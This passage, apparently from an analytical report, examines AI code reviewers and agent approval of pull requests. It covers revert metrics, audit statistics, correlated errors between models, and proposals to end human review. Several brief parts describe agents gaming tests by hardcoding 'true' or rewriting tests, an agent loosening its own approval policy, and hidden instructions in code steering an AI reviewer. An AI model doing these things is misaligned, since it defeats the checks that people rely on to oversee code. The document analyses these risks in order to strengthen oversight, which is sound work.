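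Wang reports that while merged pull requests more than doubled, the share the team reverted fell by more than 40%. The code may have become much safer, but a different mix of changes could produce the same numbers. Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes a month and reverts 50 of them. It then starts merging 1,000 small wording changes a month as well, and reverts 10 of those. The team now reverts 60 changes out of 2,000, so the share has fallen from 5% to 3%, a drop of 40%, although the original kind of change is no safer. The published figures don't include a breakdown by tier, which would show how much of the Claude Code team's improvement came from a different mix of changes.

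The team has collected pull requests that caused incidents or needed reverting, and engineers who know the code have confirmed where each bug was. The team scores its AI reviewer on this collection every day, and again whenever it changes a prompt, a tool or the model.

The team also found that one AI review may not be enough. One internal pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review and repair overnight. Engineers checked the places the AI reviewer kept flagging, and about 59% were code that had been there since the first review. The reviewer had been finding old bugs a few at a time, so its early lists were far from complete.

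The team then changed its rules for repeat reviews. The share of internal pull requests that passed in a single round of review and repair rose from 65% to 78%, and the average number of reviews before passing fell from 2.08 to 1.32. This saves time, but it is an improvement for security only if the first review now finds what later rounds used to find. The team says it also tracks the share of bugs found, but @IT's summary gives figures only for the rounds.

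The team says it still has no circuit breaker, a mechanism that would automatically require more human approvals when reverts or incidents rise. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) also points out this gap. The team's engineers want a circuit breaker before they let more changes merge without human approval. For now, people have to notice a trend on a dashboard and decide to tighten the rules. RADAR has something closer to a circuit breaker for its runbooks, because a single incident within 60 days disqualifies a runbook.

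### Where Claude Ship puts the human

When Anthropic released its AI reviewer in March 2026, developers still had to approve code changes themselves, as The Decoder's *Claude Code gets parallel AI agents that review code for bugs* reported. By late November, Anthropic was offering customers an agent that approves code changes.

Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) describes the three parts of the new product, Claude Ship. Code Review is the existing AI reviewer. PR Steward repairs failed checks, resolves conflicts with other changes and responds to review comments, but it can't approve or merge anything. Claude Approvals reads the team's policy, written in ordinary language and stored in the repository, then either approves the change or refers it to a person.

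The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) cites the product's documentation as saying that if a team turns on GitHub's automatic merging and writes a suitable policy, a change can go from pull request to merged code without a person touching it.

The product therefore lets the customer decide the human's position. A policy that requires human approval for everything keeps a person in the loop. Under a looser policy, the human is on the loop if the team assigns someone to watch what merges. PR Steward helps a little by commenting after every push to explain what it changed and how to undo it. If nobody is assigned to read those comments or check the merged changes, the human is out of the loop, even though people wrote the policy.

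The policy is itself a file in the repository, so an agent could propose a change that loosens the rules for its own later work. A team can prevent this by requiring a person to approve every edit to that file.

Anthropic warns that Claude Ship "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues", as ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* reports. The company recommends that most customers start in an observe-only mode before requiring the agent's approval for merging. This is sensible, but if people approve almost everything, an agent that does the same will agree with them nearly all the time, even if it misses flaws. The cases that matter for security are those in which a person found a real flaw in a change the agent would have approved. These may be too rare to show up in a few weeks of observation unless the team plants test flaws.

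GitHub's Copilot has also been able to approve pull requests since September 2026, according to the company's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The feature is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. Once they turn it on, Copilot's approval counts towards the number the repository requires.

So a rule that requires one approval no longer guarantees that a person has approved anything. Anthropic makes the same point in its guidance to customers, which recommends more caution than Claude Ship requires. It advises teams to assign human owners to every part of the code, require an owner's approval, and keep the owners' login details away from agents.

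Companies also disagree about which changes are safe. cubic, whose AI reviewer can also approve pull requests, lists test-only changes and small configuration edits among the changes that may not need a human reviewer. Meta is warier about tests, which seems justified for security because an agent that weakens a test can remove the check that would have stopped a later change. Small configuration edits can also be dangerous, since a single line may control who has access to a system.

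The reported results of these products have the same selection problem as RADAR's. According to a newsletter from the design company ZURB, the software company Intercom ships AI-approved changes five times faster than human-approved ones and reverts fewer of them. ZURB presents this as a reason to let a risk score decide who reviews each change. But if the score sends the easy changes to the AI, those changes should merge faster and need fewer reverts even if the AI reviews no better than a person.

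### Why reverts and incidents say little about security

Meta and the Claude Code team both use reverts and incidents to judge whether automatic approval is safe. This works for faults that people notice and undo, but a change with an undiscovered flaw, like the reset page, counts as a success.

For example, nobody had reverted the change that introduced the older bug Anthropic's AI reviewer found in TrueNAS, even though the bug was wiping encryption keys.

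A longer wait may not help. RADAR requires a clean record over 60 days, but Heartbleed went unnoticed by the public for about two years. A runbook with the highest daily cap could land up to 120,000 changes in 60 days. If its prompt led the agent to leave out the same security check in some of those changes, the runbook would keep its clean record until somebody found one of the flaws.

Systems trained or tested on these records may have the same problem. RADAR's risk score mainly predicts production incidents, so if it was trained on past incidents, code with undiscovered flaws would have counted as safe. The Claude Code team tests its AI reviewer on bugs that led to incidents or reverts. An AI reviewer could catch all of those bugs and still miss the kinds of flaw that rarely lead to incidents or reverts.

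The threshold for automatic approval can also loosen over time. A team sees several months without trouble, concludes that its rules are too strict and lets more changes through. Latent flaws cause no visible trouble, so the team may keep loosening the rules while flaws accumulate in its product. A circuit breaker that reacts to reverts and incidents wouldn't stop this, because it relies on the same signs of trouble as the team.

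These measures can even make careful work look bad. If an engineer spends a week searching merged code for vulnerabilities and reverts five changes, the revert rate goes up, whereas it would have stayed the same if the engineer hadn't looked.

Anthropic's guidance suggests a better measure, which compares the defects and vulnerabilities caught before a merge with those that reach production. This counts security flaws directly, but it includes only the production flaws that somebody has found, so a team that never searches its merged code could report a perfect result.

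### Auditing a sample of what merged

To find security flaws that haven't caused trouble yet, a team could ask a skilled reviewer to examine a random sample of the changes that merged automatically. Suppose the reviewer examines 300 changes and finds no flaws.

If a share p of all the automatically merged changes is flawed, the probability that a random sample of 300 contains no flawed change is

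(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If about 1% of the changes were flawed, a sample of 300 would contain no flawed changes 5% of the time. A higher flaw rate would make a clean sample even less likely, so statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound. When a sample is clean, dividing three by its size gives roughly this bound, as 3/300 is 1%.

The calculation assumes that the auditor never misses a flaw. If the auditor catches half of them, the probability of finding a flaw in a sampled change is p/2, and the upper bound doubles to about 2%. Half is realistic, since instructed reviewers in Braz and colleagues' experiment found 54%. The table also covers the 12% that uninstructed reviewers found.

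| Changes audited with no flaw found | Upper bound if the auditor catches every flaw | If the auditor catches half | If the auditor catches 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Even the smaller bounds can allow many flaws. If Meta audited 300 of the 331,720 changes that RADAR landed and found nothing, the 1% bound would still allow more than 3,000 flawed changes, though the real number could be zero. An audit of this size can show that automatic approval is going badly wrong, but not that serious flaws are rare enough to ignore.

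Audits also use some of the time that automatic approval saves. In the earlier queueing example, people can review 32 changes a day, and 24 of the 48 that arrive each day still need human review. Auditing 300 of the automatically approved changes over 60 working days would add five reviews a day. If the audits joined the same queue, the average time to finish a review would rise from one hour to two hours and forty minutes. The team could instead fit them into quieter periods, because an audit doesn't hold up a merge. But the longer an audit waits, the longer attackers have to exploit any flaw it finds.

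The formula treats all flaws as equally easy to find, which they aren't. An auditor who catches every SQL injection and no missing permission checks might find half of all flaws, but a clean audit from that person would be no evidence that the code has the permission checks it needs. Planting both kinds of flaw in the sample would show which kind the auditor misses.

A random sample may also consist mostly of harmless wording changes. A team could instead randomly sample each group of changes separately and take more from the groups where a mistake would do the most damage, such as changes that scored just below the threshold or touched code near the login system. It would then have to calculate a separate bound for each group.

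Auditors can also check whether the software put each change in the right risk tier. They can spot a password-reset change in the low tier much more easily than they can notice that nothing in the code compares the reset token with the address. This check might take only a minute or two per change, so a team could do it for many more than 300 changes. If auditors often find login code in the low tier, the team should fix the classifier before debating the threshold.

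### When rollback comes too late

The Claude Code team relies on fast rollback to deal with whatever gets past its other checks. Attackers can use a flaw until someone discovers and removes it, and rollback speeds up only the removal. Turning off a flag may take a minute, but if attackers have been using the flaw for six months, taking an hour would hardly be worse.

Removing the code also doesn't undo everything it has done. Anthropic's guidance includes a sample review of a new page for an insurance company's customers. The program logs the full response from an older system, including the policyholder's name, whenever an error occurs. Reverting the change would keep new names out of the log, but the old ones would remain there and in any copies until someone deleted them. Deleting them wouldn't undo the disclosure to anyone who had already read them.

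The reset page has the same problem. Turning it off would prevent further takeovers, but an attacker might already have copied private messages or still be logged in to a stolen account. The team would have to end those sessions, work out which accounts were taken over and warn their owners. It might not be able to identify every affected account, because a successful attack looks like an ordinary password reset in the logs.

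Rollback is also slower for software that runs on customers' computers, because customers have to install the corrected version. An automatic updater usually does this for them, but a bad change to the updater could stop it from delivering the fix. The Claude Code team requires one human approval for changes to its updater.

A score that predicts incidents doesn't measure how much harm they would do. Two changes could be equally likely to go wrong, even though one would misplace a button and the other would expose customers' records. A team can account for this by requiring a person to approve any change whose worst plausible effect couldn't be undone, however low its score. The reset page would then need a person's approval even if it had passed every automatic check. The approver might still miss the flaw, but the review would happen before any customer had lost an account.

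## Whether a second AI is an independent check on the first

When a change merges without a person's approval, any flaw that the AI reviewer misses reaches customers unless another automatic check catches it. That check could be a second AI reviewer, and Monperrus's case for ending routine human review relies on agents that check each other independently. How much a second AI helps depends on how often both miss the same flaw, which can't be calculated from their separate miss rates.

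### How shared mistakes weaken a second review

Suppose two reviewers each miss a share m of the flaws. The probability that both miss a given flaw is

m² + φm(1 − m)

Here φ (phi) is the correlation between the two reviewers' misses. It is 0 if their misses are unrelated and 1 if they always miss the same flaws.

If each reviewer misses 20% of flaws and their misses are unrelated, 4% of flaws slip past both (0.2 × 0.2). If the correlation between their misses (φ) is 0.5, 12% slip past both (0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16). If φ is 1, 20% slip past both, so the second review catches nothing the first missed.

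If one of these AI reviewers works with a person who misses 60% of flaws, and their misses are unrelated, together they also miss 12% (0.2 × 0.6). The person is three times as likely to miss a flaw as the second AI, but catches just as many of the flaws the first AI misses as the second AI does when φ is 0.5. A weak reviewer can therefore be worth keeping if its errors differ from the strong one's.

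However, a person's misses are probably related to the AI's. Some flaws, perhaps including missing checks, are hard for everyone. The person has also usually seen the AI's verdict. By the figures from Tufano and colleagues' experiment, developers who started from ChatGPT's review found only about 14% of the problems it had missed. If the person in the example caught 14% of the AI's misses instead of 40%, the pair would miss 17% of flaws, not much better than the 20% the AI misses alone.

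The human reviewer adds less than their own miss rate suggests, whether because of automation bias or because the remaining problems are difficult. No study seems to have measured the correlation between human and AI misses for security flaws, whether or not the person has seen the AI's verdict.

### How often models share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

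The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong and doesn't measure how often that happened, so it is not a value of φ. Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade the others, which is closer to code review. The grader marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overrated models less accurate than itself. An AI reviewer that shares a coding agent's misconception would approve the faulty code for the same reason.

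In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much models agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more capable models made more similar mistakes. If that trend has continued, better AI reviewers each miss fewer flaws, but a second reviewer catches a smaller share of the flaws the first one missed. The study tested older models on multiple-choice questions, though, and searching code for a flaw is a different task.

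Tests on vulnerable code also found shared gaps. In one benchmark reported by *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 detected 71 of 78 vulnerable samples and wrongly flagged 26 of 72 safe ones. GPT-5.4 detected 58 and wrongly flagged 24. Every model got some of the same samples wrong, including the specialised security model that came top. *QuiLL* (2025), which included small and older models, found that the models tended to recognise the same published vulnerabilities and that none reasoned correctly about certain others.

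More evidence comes from N-version programming, in which several programs written separately from one specification vote on each answer. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than unrelated errors would explain. Letting five programs vote raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independence would have allowed. When one model wrote all the programs, the share fell below 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt.

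In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people each write a missile-launch program from the same specification, and found that the programs often failed on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by agents. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the failures were independent.

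Voting still helped a good deal. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the groups had no failures. But at these failure rates, groups would have averaged fewer than one failure if the programs' errors had been unrelated.

Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Switching to another model doesn't fix this. For example, the engineer who wanted password resets to work on another device didn't mention tokens from other accounts, so any AI reviewer that only checks the page against her request will start with the same omission.

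Both studies measured how models write code, and models may do better at reviewing it. A majority vote works only if most of the programs are right, but one reviewer's correct warning can be enough to block a change. The reviewer also has finished code to examine and can check it for missing pieces.

### A fresh session with the same model

The simplest second reviewer is the same model in a new session, without the conversation that produced the code. The Claude Code team does this. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) describes the same practice at the company GA technologies, whose review system, Kleene, starts its reviewers without the coding agent's history. The rationale is that a model that can still see its earlier reasoning may justify it instead of testing it.

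*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether Claude reviews its own work better in a fresh session than in the one that produced it. The test used 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Claude found about 27% of the errors in a fresh session and 28% in the original session. In a second review in the original session, it found 23%, and a larger share of its reports were wrong. The fresh session did significantly better than this second review, but not significantly better than a single review in the original session.

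Song originally reported that a fresh session also had an advantage over a single self-review, but withdrew that claim after excluding a run whose records might not have been genuine model output. So there is some evidence against asking the same session to look again, but little evidence that a fresh session finds more than a single ordinary self-review does.

It is also unclear whether models favour their own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) compared how models rate a code patch presented as neutral input with how they rate it presented as their own earlier output, and concludes that AI monitors are more lenient towards their own output. *Style, Not Self* (2026) suggests that some apparent favouritism is a preference for a particular coding style. Claude Haiku chose its own code over DeepSeek's 75% of the time, but Gemini and DeepSeek also chose Claude's code about 64% of the time.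 Claude tended to prefer code with documentation, and its preference for its own code disappeared once the researchers standardised the style.

Guey and Bougault (2026) tested text instead of code in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*. Four models rejected correct fixes to their own drafts about as often as models that hadn't written the drafts did, though the study could have missed a difference of up to about 13 percentage points.

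Hiding who wrote the code takes almost no effort, so it is worth doing even if the bias is small. But it only addresses favouritism. If a model doesn't check whose token it is, a fresh copy of that model may well not check either.

### A model from another developer

A model from another company was trained differently, so it might notice problems that the first model misses. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 116 programming-contest problems. One model wrote a solution. A reviewer then read it without running it and submitted either the original or a corrected version. The table gives the share of solutions that passed hidden tests.

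| Writer | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude's review helped GPT-5.5 a lot, but GPT-5.5's review made Claude's code worse, fixing 3 failed solutions and breaking 13 that worked. A reviewer that only comments couldn't have broken those solutions itself, but an agent that followed its mistaken comments could have. Claude was also the stronger programmer, so its reviews may have helped more because of its skill than because it was a different model. None of the coding problems involved security.

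*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) comes closer to measuring φ. In the experiment, GPT-5.4 reviewed the same 30 pieces of Claude's work, which contained 150 planted errors. In the main comparison, a fresh Claude session found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. The two found 35 of the same errors, and both missed 65. If their misses had been unrelated, both would have missed about 54. These counts give a φ of about 0.31.

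GPT-5.4 found 29 of the 94 errors that one Claude session missed, while another Claude session found only 8. Song's results don't separate the benefit of a different model from the benefit of a better one, because the other Claude sessions were weak throughout and two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as one from each model, with no statistically significant difference. Only ten of the 30 pieces were code. An automatic matcher decided which errors each review had found, and nobody checked its decisions by hand.

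With those cautions, the estimate allows a rough comparison with a human reviewer. If φ is 0.31 and two AI reviewers each miss 20% of flaws, about 9% get past both. In the 2022 experiment by Braz and colleagues, people told to look for security flaws missed 46%, and people given no security instruction missed 88%. If a person's misses were unrelated to the AI's, pairing one of the AI reviewers with someone from the first group would also leave about 9% of flaws undetected, and pairing it with someone from the second would leave about 18%. On these numbers, another developer's model is roughly as good a second check as an attentive person who hasn't seen the AI's verdict, and much better than a person who isn't thinking about security. But the figures come from very different experiments, so they don't establish that the model and the attentive person are equally good.

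Osmani offers a more optimistic figure, from an engineer who ran four AI review tools on 146 pull requests. Of the 617 locations that drew a comment, 93.4% were flagged by only one tool. Osmani takes this as a reason to run two tools that work differently. But although the tools reported different things, they could still have missed the same problems. For example, one could comment on slow queries and another on error messages while both overlooked every missing permission check.

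To estimate φ, a team needs a set of known flaws, including ones that both reviewers miss. It could plant 100 flaws in code and run both reviewers on it. If each reviewer misses 20, they should miss about 4 of the same flaws when their misses are unrelated, and about 12 when φ is 0.5. Even this small test would be more informative than counting how often the reviewers' comments overlap.

### One developer's log

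In an October 2026 blog post, *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), the developer paddo responded to the Claude Code team's account of its process, objecting that every AI reviewer in it is Claude. In paddo's own projects, Codex, Grok or Gemini reviews changes after Claude does. Over about five weeks, paddo logged 51 such reviews of changes that Claude had passed, and 29 found at least one serious bug. One bug let a user read another user's files. Another let any web page stop the app, because a local control server accepted requests without checking who sent them.

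This is an anecdote, and paddo acknowledges several of its weaknesses. One large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews. Some code changed between Claude's review and the later one, so Claude may never have seen some of the bugs. Claude ran at medium effort. A small model extracted the counts from the reports, and paddo only spot-checked those counts.

The log also has no comparison with a second review by Claude. On the Claude Code team, AI reviews kept finding old bugs that earlier rounds had missed, so another Claude review might have found many of paddo's bugs too.

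Claude also judged whether each of the other models' findings was real, and rejected about a quarter of them. This removes false alarms but could also remove correct warnings. If Claude missed a flaw because it misunderstood the attack, it might reject another model's report of that flaw for the same reason. A team that wants the benefit of a different model could have a person settle these disagreements, or require a test that demonstrates the flaw.

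### Tools that fail for different reasons

Checks that don't use a language model may be less likely to share the AI reviewer's mistakes. Text inside a change can mislead an AI reviewer, whereas the result of a test that runs the program depends on what the code does.

Static analysis examines code without running it. A tool such as GitHub's CodeQL can apply a rule that traces outside input through the program to a database query, and it applies that rule the same way to every change. This could compensate for some weaknesses of language models, which often lose track of the order of execution in complicated code, according to *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026). They also overlook places where the program has already made an input safe. Some systems combine the two methods, using a model to work out what library functions do and a tool such as CodeQL to make the final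 detection.

*Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) points out that language models can detect subtle logic errors that rule-based tools can't. A standard set of rules would probably pass the reset page, because no general rule specifies which account a token belongs to. The team could write a rule for this if someone thought of it.

Fuzzing runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes or other signs of failure. It is particularly good at finding memory errors that reviewers miss when reading code. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, all 48 programs had passed 200 tests before a million random inputs exposed failures in some of them. But the researchers had a reference program that supplied the right answers. A fuzzer that only looks for crashes would pass the faulty reset page, because the page gives access to someone else's account without crashing.

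A formal proof establishes mathematically that code meets a written specification for every possible input. The faulty page can't pass if the specification limits a token to changing the password of the account it was issued for, but it can pass with a valid proof if the specification requires only that the token exist and not have expired. Proofs take considerable effort, so a team might reserve them for small, critical parts of a product.

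Static analysis tools are independent of the AI reviewer only if it doesn't see their results first. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that AI vulnerability auditors defer, though unevenly, to evidence from static analysis. An AI reviewer that has seen a clean report may search less carefully, as a person might. Song describes a small pilot in which AI reviewers that could see earlier conclusions merely confirmed them. Running the checks separately and combining the results afterwards avoids this problem.

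Tests, rules and specifications can also repeat the author's mistakes. If the agent that forgot to compare the token with the address also writes the tests, it will probably forget to test a mismatched pair. A different model, or a person who has never seen the code, might think of it. The test needs to enforce a simple rule, that a token issued for one account must never change the password of another. The faulty page will then fail the test even if no reviewer notices the missing check.

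## Human out of the loop: code that no person reviews

With enough tests like the one for mismatched tokens, plus AI reviewers, a team might not need a human to review its code. Monperrus argues that most changes already don't need human review, and a few teams no longer require anyone to read code.

### The argument for ending routine human review

Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, published *The End of Code Review* in June 2026. He ran no new experiment and builds his case from earlier studies. It has three premises:

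1. Coding agents can serve every purpose of code review, at lower cost and on more changes than people can handle.
2. Human review of agent-written code gives only the appearance of assurance, and it can't keep up with the agents.
3. For routine changes, mandatory human review now costs more than it is worth.

He concludes that an independent agent should review agent-written code, and that people should step in only when the agents report uncertainty or a change crosses a set risk threshold. The claim about costs would justify this conclusion by itself, and the other two claims mainly give reasons to believe it.

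### Whether agents can do everything a reviewer does

Much of Monperrus's evidence about agents comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems reported to open-source Python projects. An agent reads a problem report and changes the code, and it succeeds if the project's tests then pass. GPT-4 solved about 1.7% of the problems in an early attempt, and the best agents solved more than 70% by late 2025.

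That is remarkable progress, but SWE-bench measures repair rather than review. The agent is given a description of the problem, while a reviewer has to work out whether there is one. An agent could probably fix the reset page in minutes if it were told that "a token from one account works on another", but neither the engineer nor the AI reviewer was told this.

He relies on studies from 2022 and 2023 to argue that AI review comments are about as good as those of trained people. Those studies tested older systems, so they are weak evidence about current agents, which are probably much better. On c-CRAB, a newer and more direct test, four AI reviewers together covered fewer than half of the points that people had raised. For security, he cites a comparison of AI agents with professionals at penetration testing, or attacking a running system with its owner's permission. That work is closer to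 Mozilla's search for bugs than to reviewing a single code change.

In a longer, more cautious draft of the paper, Monperrus lists a controlled comparison of agents and human reviewers as future research, and admits that without it, claims about which is better "rest on proxy evidence".

He also lists team awareness as a purpose of review, but never explains how agents would provide it. An agent could send everyone a summary of each change, but that would help only if people read it. The managers at Microsoft who wanted review to stop anyone from making changes "secretly" would presumably not accept an agent in place of a second person.

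Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, reports another objection, from David Poll, who thinks the main question in code review is "Should this be part of my product?" But a team can settle that before an agent starts work, as with the unnecessary reset page. *Agents Supersede the Reviewer, Not the Review*, a direct reply to Monperrus, accepts that agents have taken over reading code line by line for defects.

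### Whether human approval is only an appearance

Monperrus cites a 2015 paper by Czerwonka and colleagues to support his claim that people approve agent-written code without real scrutiny. The paper predates coding agents by years, so it can't be evidence of how people review the agents' work. Better evidence has appeared since, including Yu and colleagues' finding that reviewers of agent-written changes approve more and comment less over time. The arithmetic of review queues also supports his argument about scale.

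But in the experiment by Braz and colleagues, people who knew to look for security flaws found about half of them, so "only the appearance" is too strong. They had one short change to read and nothing else waiting, which suggests much of the problem is overload.

Monperrus keeps human approval for the riskiest changes, which only helps if people can sometimes provide real assurance. His proposal makes more sense as a way to give people fewer changes so that they can read those properly. On that reading, the dispute is about how many changes a person can review well, and which ones.

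Jain (2026), in *How to Kill the Code Review*, adds that teams shipped software for decades without line-by-line review. One veteran engineer told him that the practice wasn't widespread until around 2012 to 2014. But at least one person had thought about each line of that earlier code, because a person wrote it. That is no longer true when an agent writes a change and nobody reviews it.

### When a human review costs more than it saves

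According to Monperrus, developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review, and often wait more than a day for useful comments on their own code. As AI reviewers improve, they leave fewer flaws for people to find, but human review takes just as long. At some point it is no longer worth the time. He believes that point has passed for routine changes, but he doesn't calculate it.

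A rough calculation is possible. If catching flaws is the only benefit, a human review is worth its cost when

p × c × D > r

Here p is the share of changes that still contain a flaw after the AI review, and c is the probability that the person catches it. D is the average damage from a flaw that gets through, and r is the cost of the review, including any delay.

In the earlier example of an AI reviewer, p is about 0.6%. Suppose the review costs $50.

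| Assumptions | Damage per flaw at which a $50 review pays for itself |
|---|---|
| p = 0.6%, and the person catches half of the remaining flaws | about $17,000 |
| p = 0.6%, and the person catches 14%, as Tufano's figures suggest for people who start from an AI's review | about $60,000 |
| p = 0.06% because AI reviewers have improved, and the person catches half | about $170,000 |

On these invented numbers, Monperrus is likely to be right about changes such as rewording a help page. Hardly any mistake there could cost $17,000, so spending $50 to review each change wastes money. Better AI reviewers raise the threshold further, as he predicts. But a flaw that exposes every customer's account could cost far more than any figure in the table, and an average over "routine" changes doesn't show which few could introduce such a flaw.

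He also overstates the advantages of AI review when he calls it "instantaneous, deterministic, and auditable". Anthropic's reviews take minutes, and repeat reviews on the Claude Code team found bugs that the first review missed.

### Five objections and his replies

Monperrus answers five objections to his proposal.

| Objection | His reply |
|---|---|
| An AI reviewer may approve a flawed change when an unsure person would say so | Run several independent agents, require them to agree, and train them to admit when they don't know |
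| A model may overlook the same kinds of vulnerability that it tends to write | Use leading models that specialise in security for the security approval |
| An attacker can hide instructions to the AI reviewer in the code | There is no complete defence yet, so teams must treat this as a major threat |
| Agents may not understand a product's long-term design | Design documents and separate architecture reviews protect the design better than reading diffs does |
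| Agents can't make ethical judgments, and nobody is accountable for their approval | Ethical questions belong in the requirements and in monitoring after release, with risky changes going to a person |

The reply about design is convincing, since most review comments concern small improvements. The reply about several agents depends on how independent the agents are, and models tend to make the same mistakes. Specialised security models may help, but the reports he cites compare them with static-analysis tools and other automatic methods. Answering the objection would require evidence that these models catch the flaws the coding agent's own model misses.

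He largely concedes the point about hidden instructions. A person who finds a comment telling reviewers to ignore the next function will probably look at that function harder, whereas an AI reviewer might obey. This is a problem for open-source projects, where he expects agents to relieve overworked maintainers, because those projects accept changes from strangers and anyone can put text in front of the AI reviewer.

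The longer draft's discussion of accountability compares agents with builds and security scanners, which already block releases without a named person behind every verdict. But a scanner's pass shows only that its own rules found nothing. An agent's approval would be a much broader claim, because it would replace a person's judgment that the whole change is fit to merge.

### The changes he would leave to people

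Despite his paper's title, Monperrus would still require human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable. He also expects people to handle changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen. For most other changes, including small features, bug fixes, updates to outside libraries and reorganised code, he thinks an agent's approval is enough. Meta and the Claude Code team already divide their changes similarly.

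The reset page belongs on both of his lists because it is a small feature but also a high-risk one, since it controls access to accounts. Updates to outside libraries raise the same difficulty, because an attacker who takes over a library can send malicious code to every product that installs the new version. He lets each team set the risk threshold, so the safety of his proposal depends on how well the team decides which list a change belongs on.

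### StrongDM's software factory

StrongDM sells software that controls who can get into a company's computer systems. In July 2025 it set up a three-person AI team. The following February, McCarthy (2026), the company's co-founder and technology chief, published the team's rules in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*. Under these rules, people must neither write nor review code.

The team soon found that ordinary tests weren't enough. An agent could pass a narrow test by writing a function that always returned "true", or could rewrite a test stored with the code. So the team wrote "scenarios", which describe a user completing a task from start to finish. It often keeps these outside the code base, where the coding agent can't see them, and has a language model judge the results.

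To run the scenarios, the team built working imitations of services that its software connects to, such as Slack, Google Drive and the login service Okta. Willison (2026), who visited the team in October 2025, explains in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* that agents built these largely from public documentation. The team checks an imitation by testing whether it works with the software libraries that programmers normally use to connect to the real service. With the imitations, the team can run thousands of scenarios an hour, including failures too dangerous to cause in a live service.

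The team measures success by "satisfaction", the fraction of scenario runs that would probably satisfy the user. This suits a product whose output varies, but it is a poor measure of security. Suppose the team tests the reset page 1,000 times, and one run tries a token on somebody else's account. If only that run fails, satisfaction is 99.9%, although an attacker can take over any account. A security rule has to hold in every run, so the team would need to stop if even one run broke it.

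According to StrongDM's *The Principles*, agents keep working until the hidden scenarios pass and stay passing, but McCarthy doesn't state what score counts as a pass.

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* raises another problem, Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good one once people, or here agents, aim at it. Hiding the scenarios from the agent reduces this risk. But if the agent learns after each attempt which scenarios it failed, it can gradually adapt to them without getting better at situations they don't cover.

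McCarthy publishes no satisfaction scores, defect counts or security results, but the team has released one program of about 32,000 lines that outsiders can inspect. McCarthy recommends spending $1,000 or more per engineer per day on AI use. Willison calculates that this comes to $20,000 per engineer per month and finds the method far less interesting at that price. Willison was also struck that a team would build security software from code that nobody had reviewed.

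The security company Delinea has since bought StrongDM, as Ordman (2026) announced on 5 March in *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization*. Two weeks later, Yubico (2026), which makes physical security keys, announced a joint product with Delinea for "AI Software Factories". The product pauses an automatic process before a step with serious consequences, such as releasing software to customers, until a person approves it with a key. This proves that a person agreed, but that person may not have read any code. The announcement doesn't show that StrongDM's AI team changed its rules, though Delinea evidently expects some customers to want a person involved before release.

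*How to Build Your Own Software Factory* (2026), written in May by a founding member of the AI team, is also less strict than the February rules. It recommends letting obvious work through and having "the scary stuff" wait for a person. That checkpoint may come after the agent plans and before it writes code, in which case the person would never see the diff. The post lists ways a factory can fail: a test may check the wrong thing, an agent may learn to satisfy the tests instead of the user, and an imitation service may gradually stop matching the real one.

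In June, *CVE-2026-4387* (Walker, 2026) described a flaw in StrongDM's desktop application that the company has since fixed. An attacker could copy the files that stored a user's login session and use them on another computer to get in. Without evidence that agents wrote the affected code, this flaw should not count against the software factory. But scenarios can easily miss this kind of flaw, because an honest user has no reason to copy those files to another machine.

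### OpenAI's agent-built product

The OpenAI team that Lopopolo describes also writes nothing by hand, but its engineers may read the code if they want to. The team started with three engineers and an empty repository in late August 2025, and merged about 1,500 pull requests over five months.

The product's million lines, spread over 1,500 pull requests, average roughly 670 lines each. At the reported average of 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, each engineer would have had to read more than 2,000 lines a day to review everything, though some of those lines were documentation and tests. In the study by Braz and colleagues, people missed many of the flaws even in much shorter changes.

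Several automatic checks replace human review. Codex reviews its own change, asks other agents to review it, and revises it until they all approve. It can start the product, operate it through a web browser and read its logs. When it fixes a bug, it can record one video of the bug and another of the repaired version. Codex also wrote rules that control which parts of the program may depend on which others.

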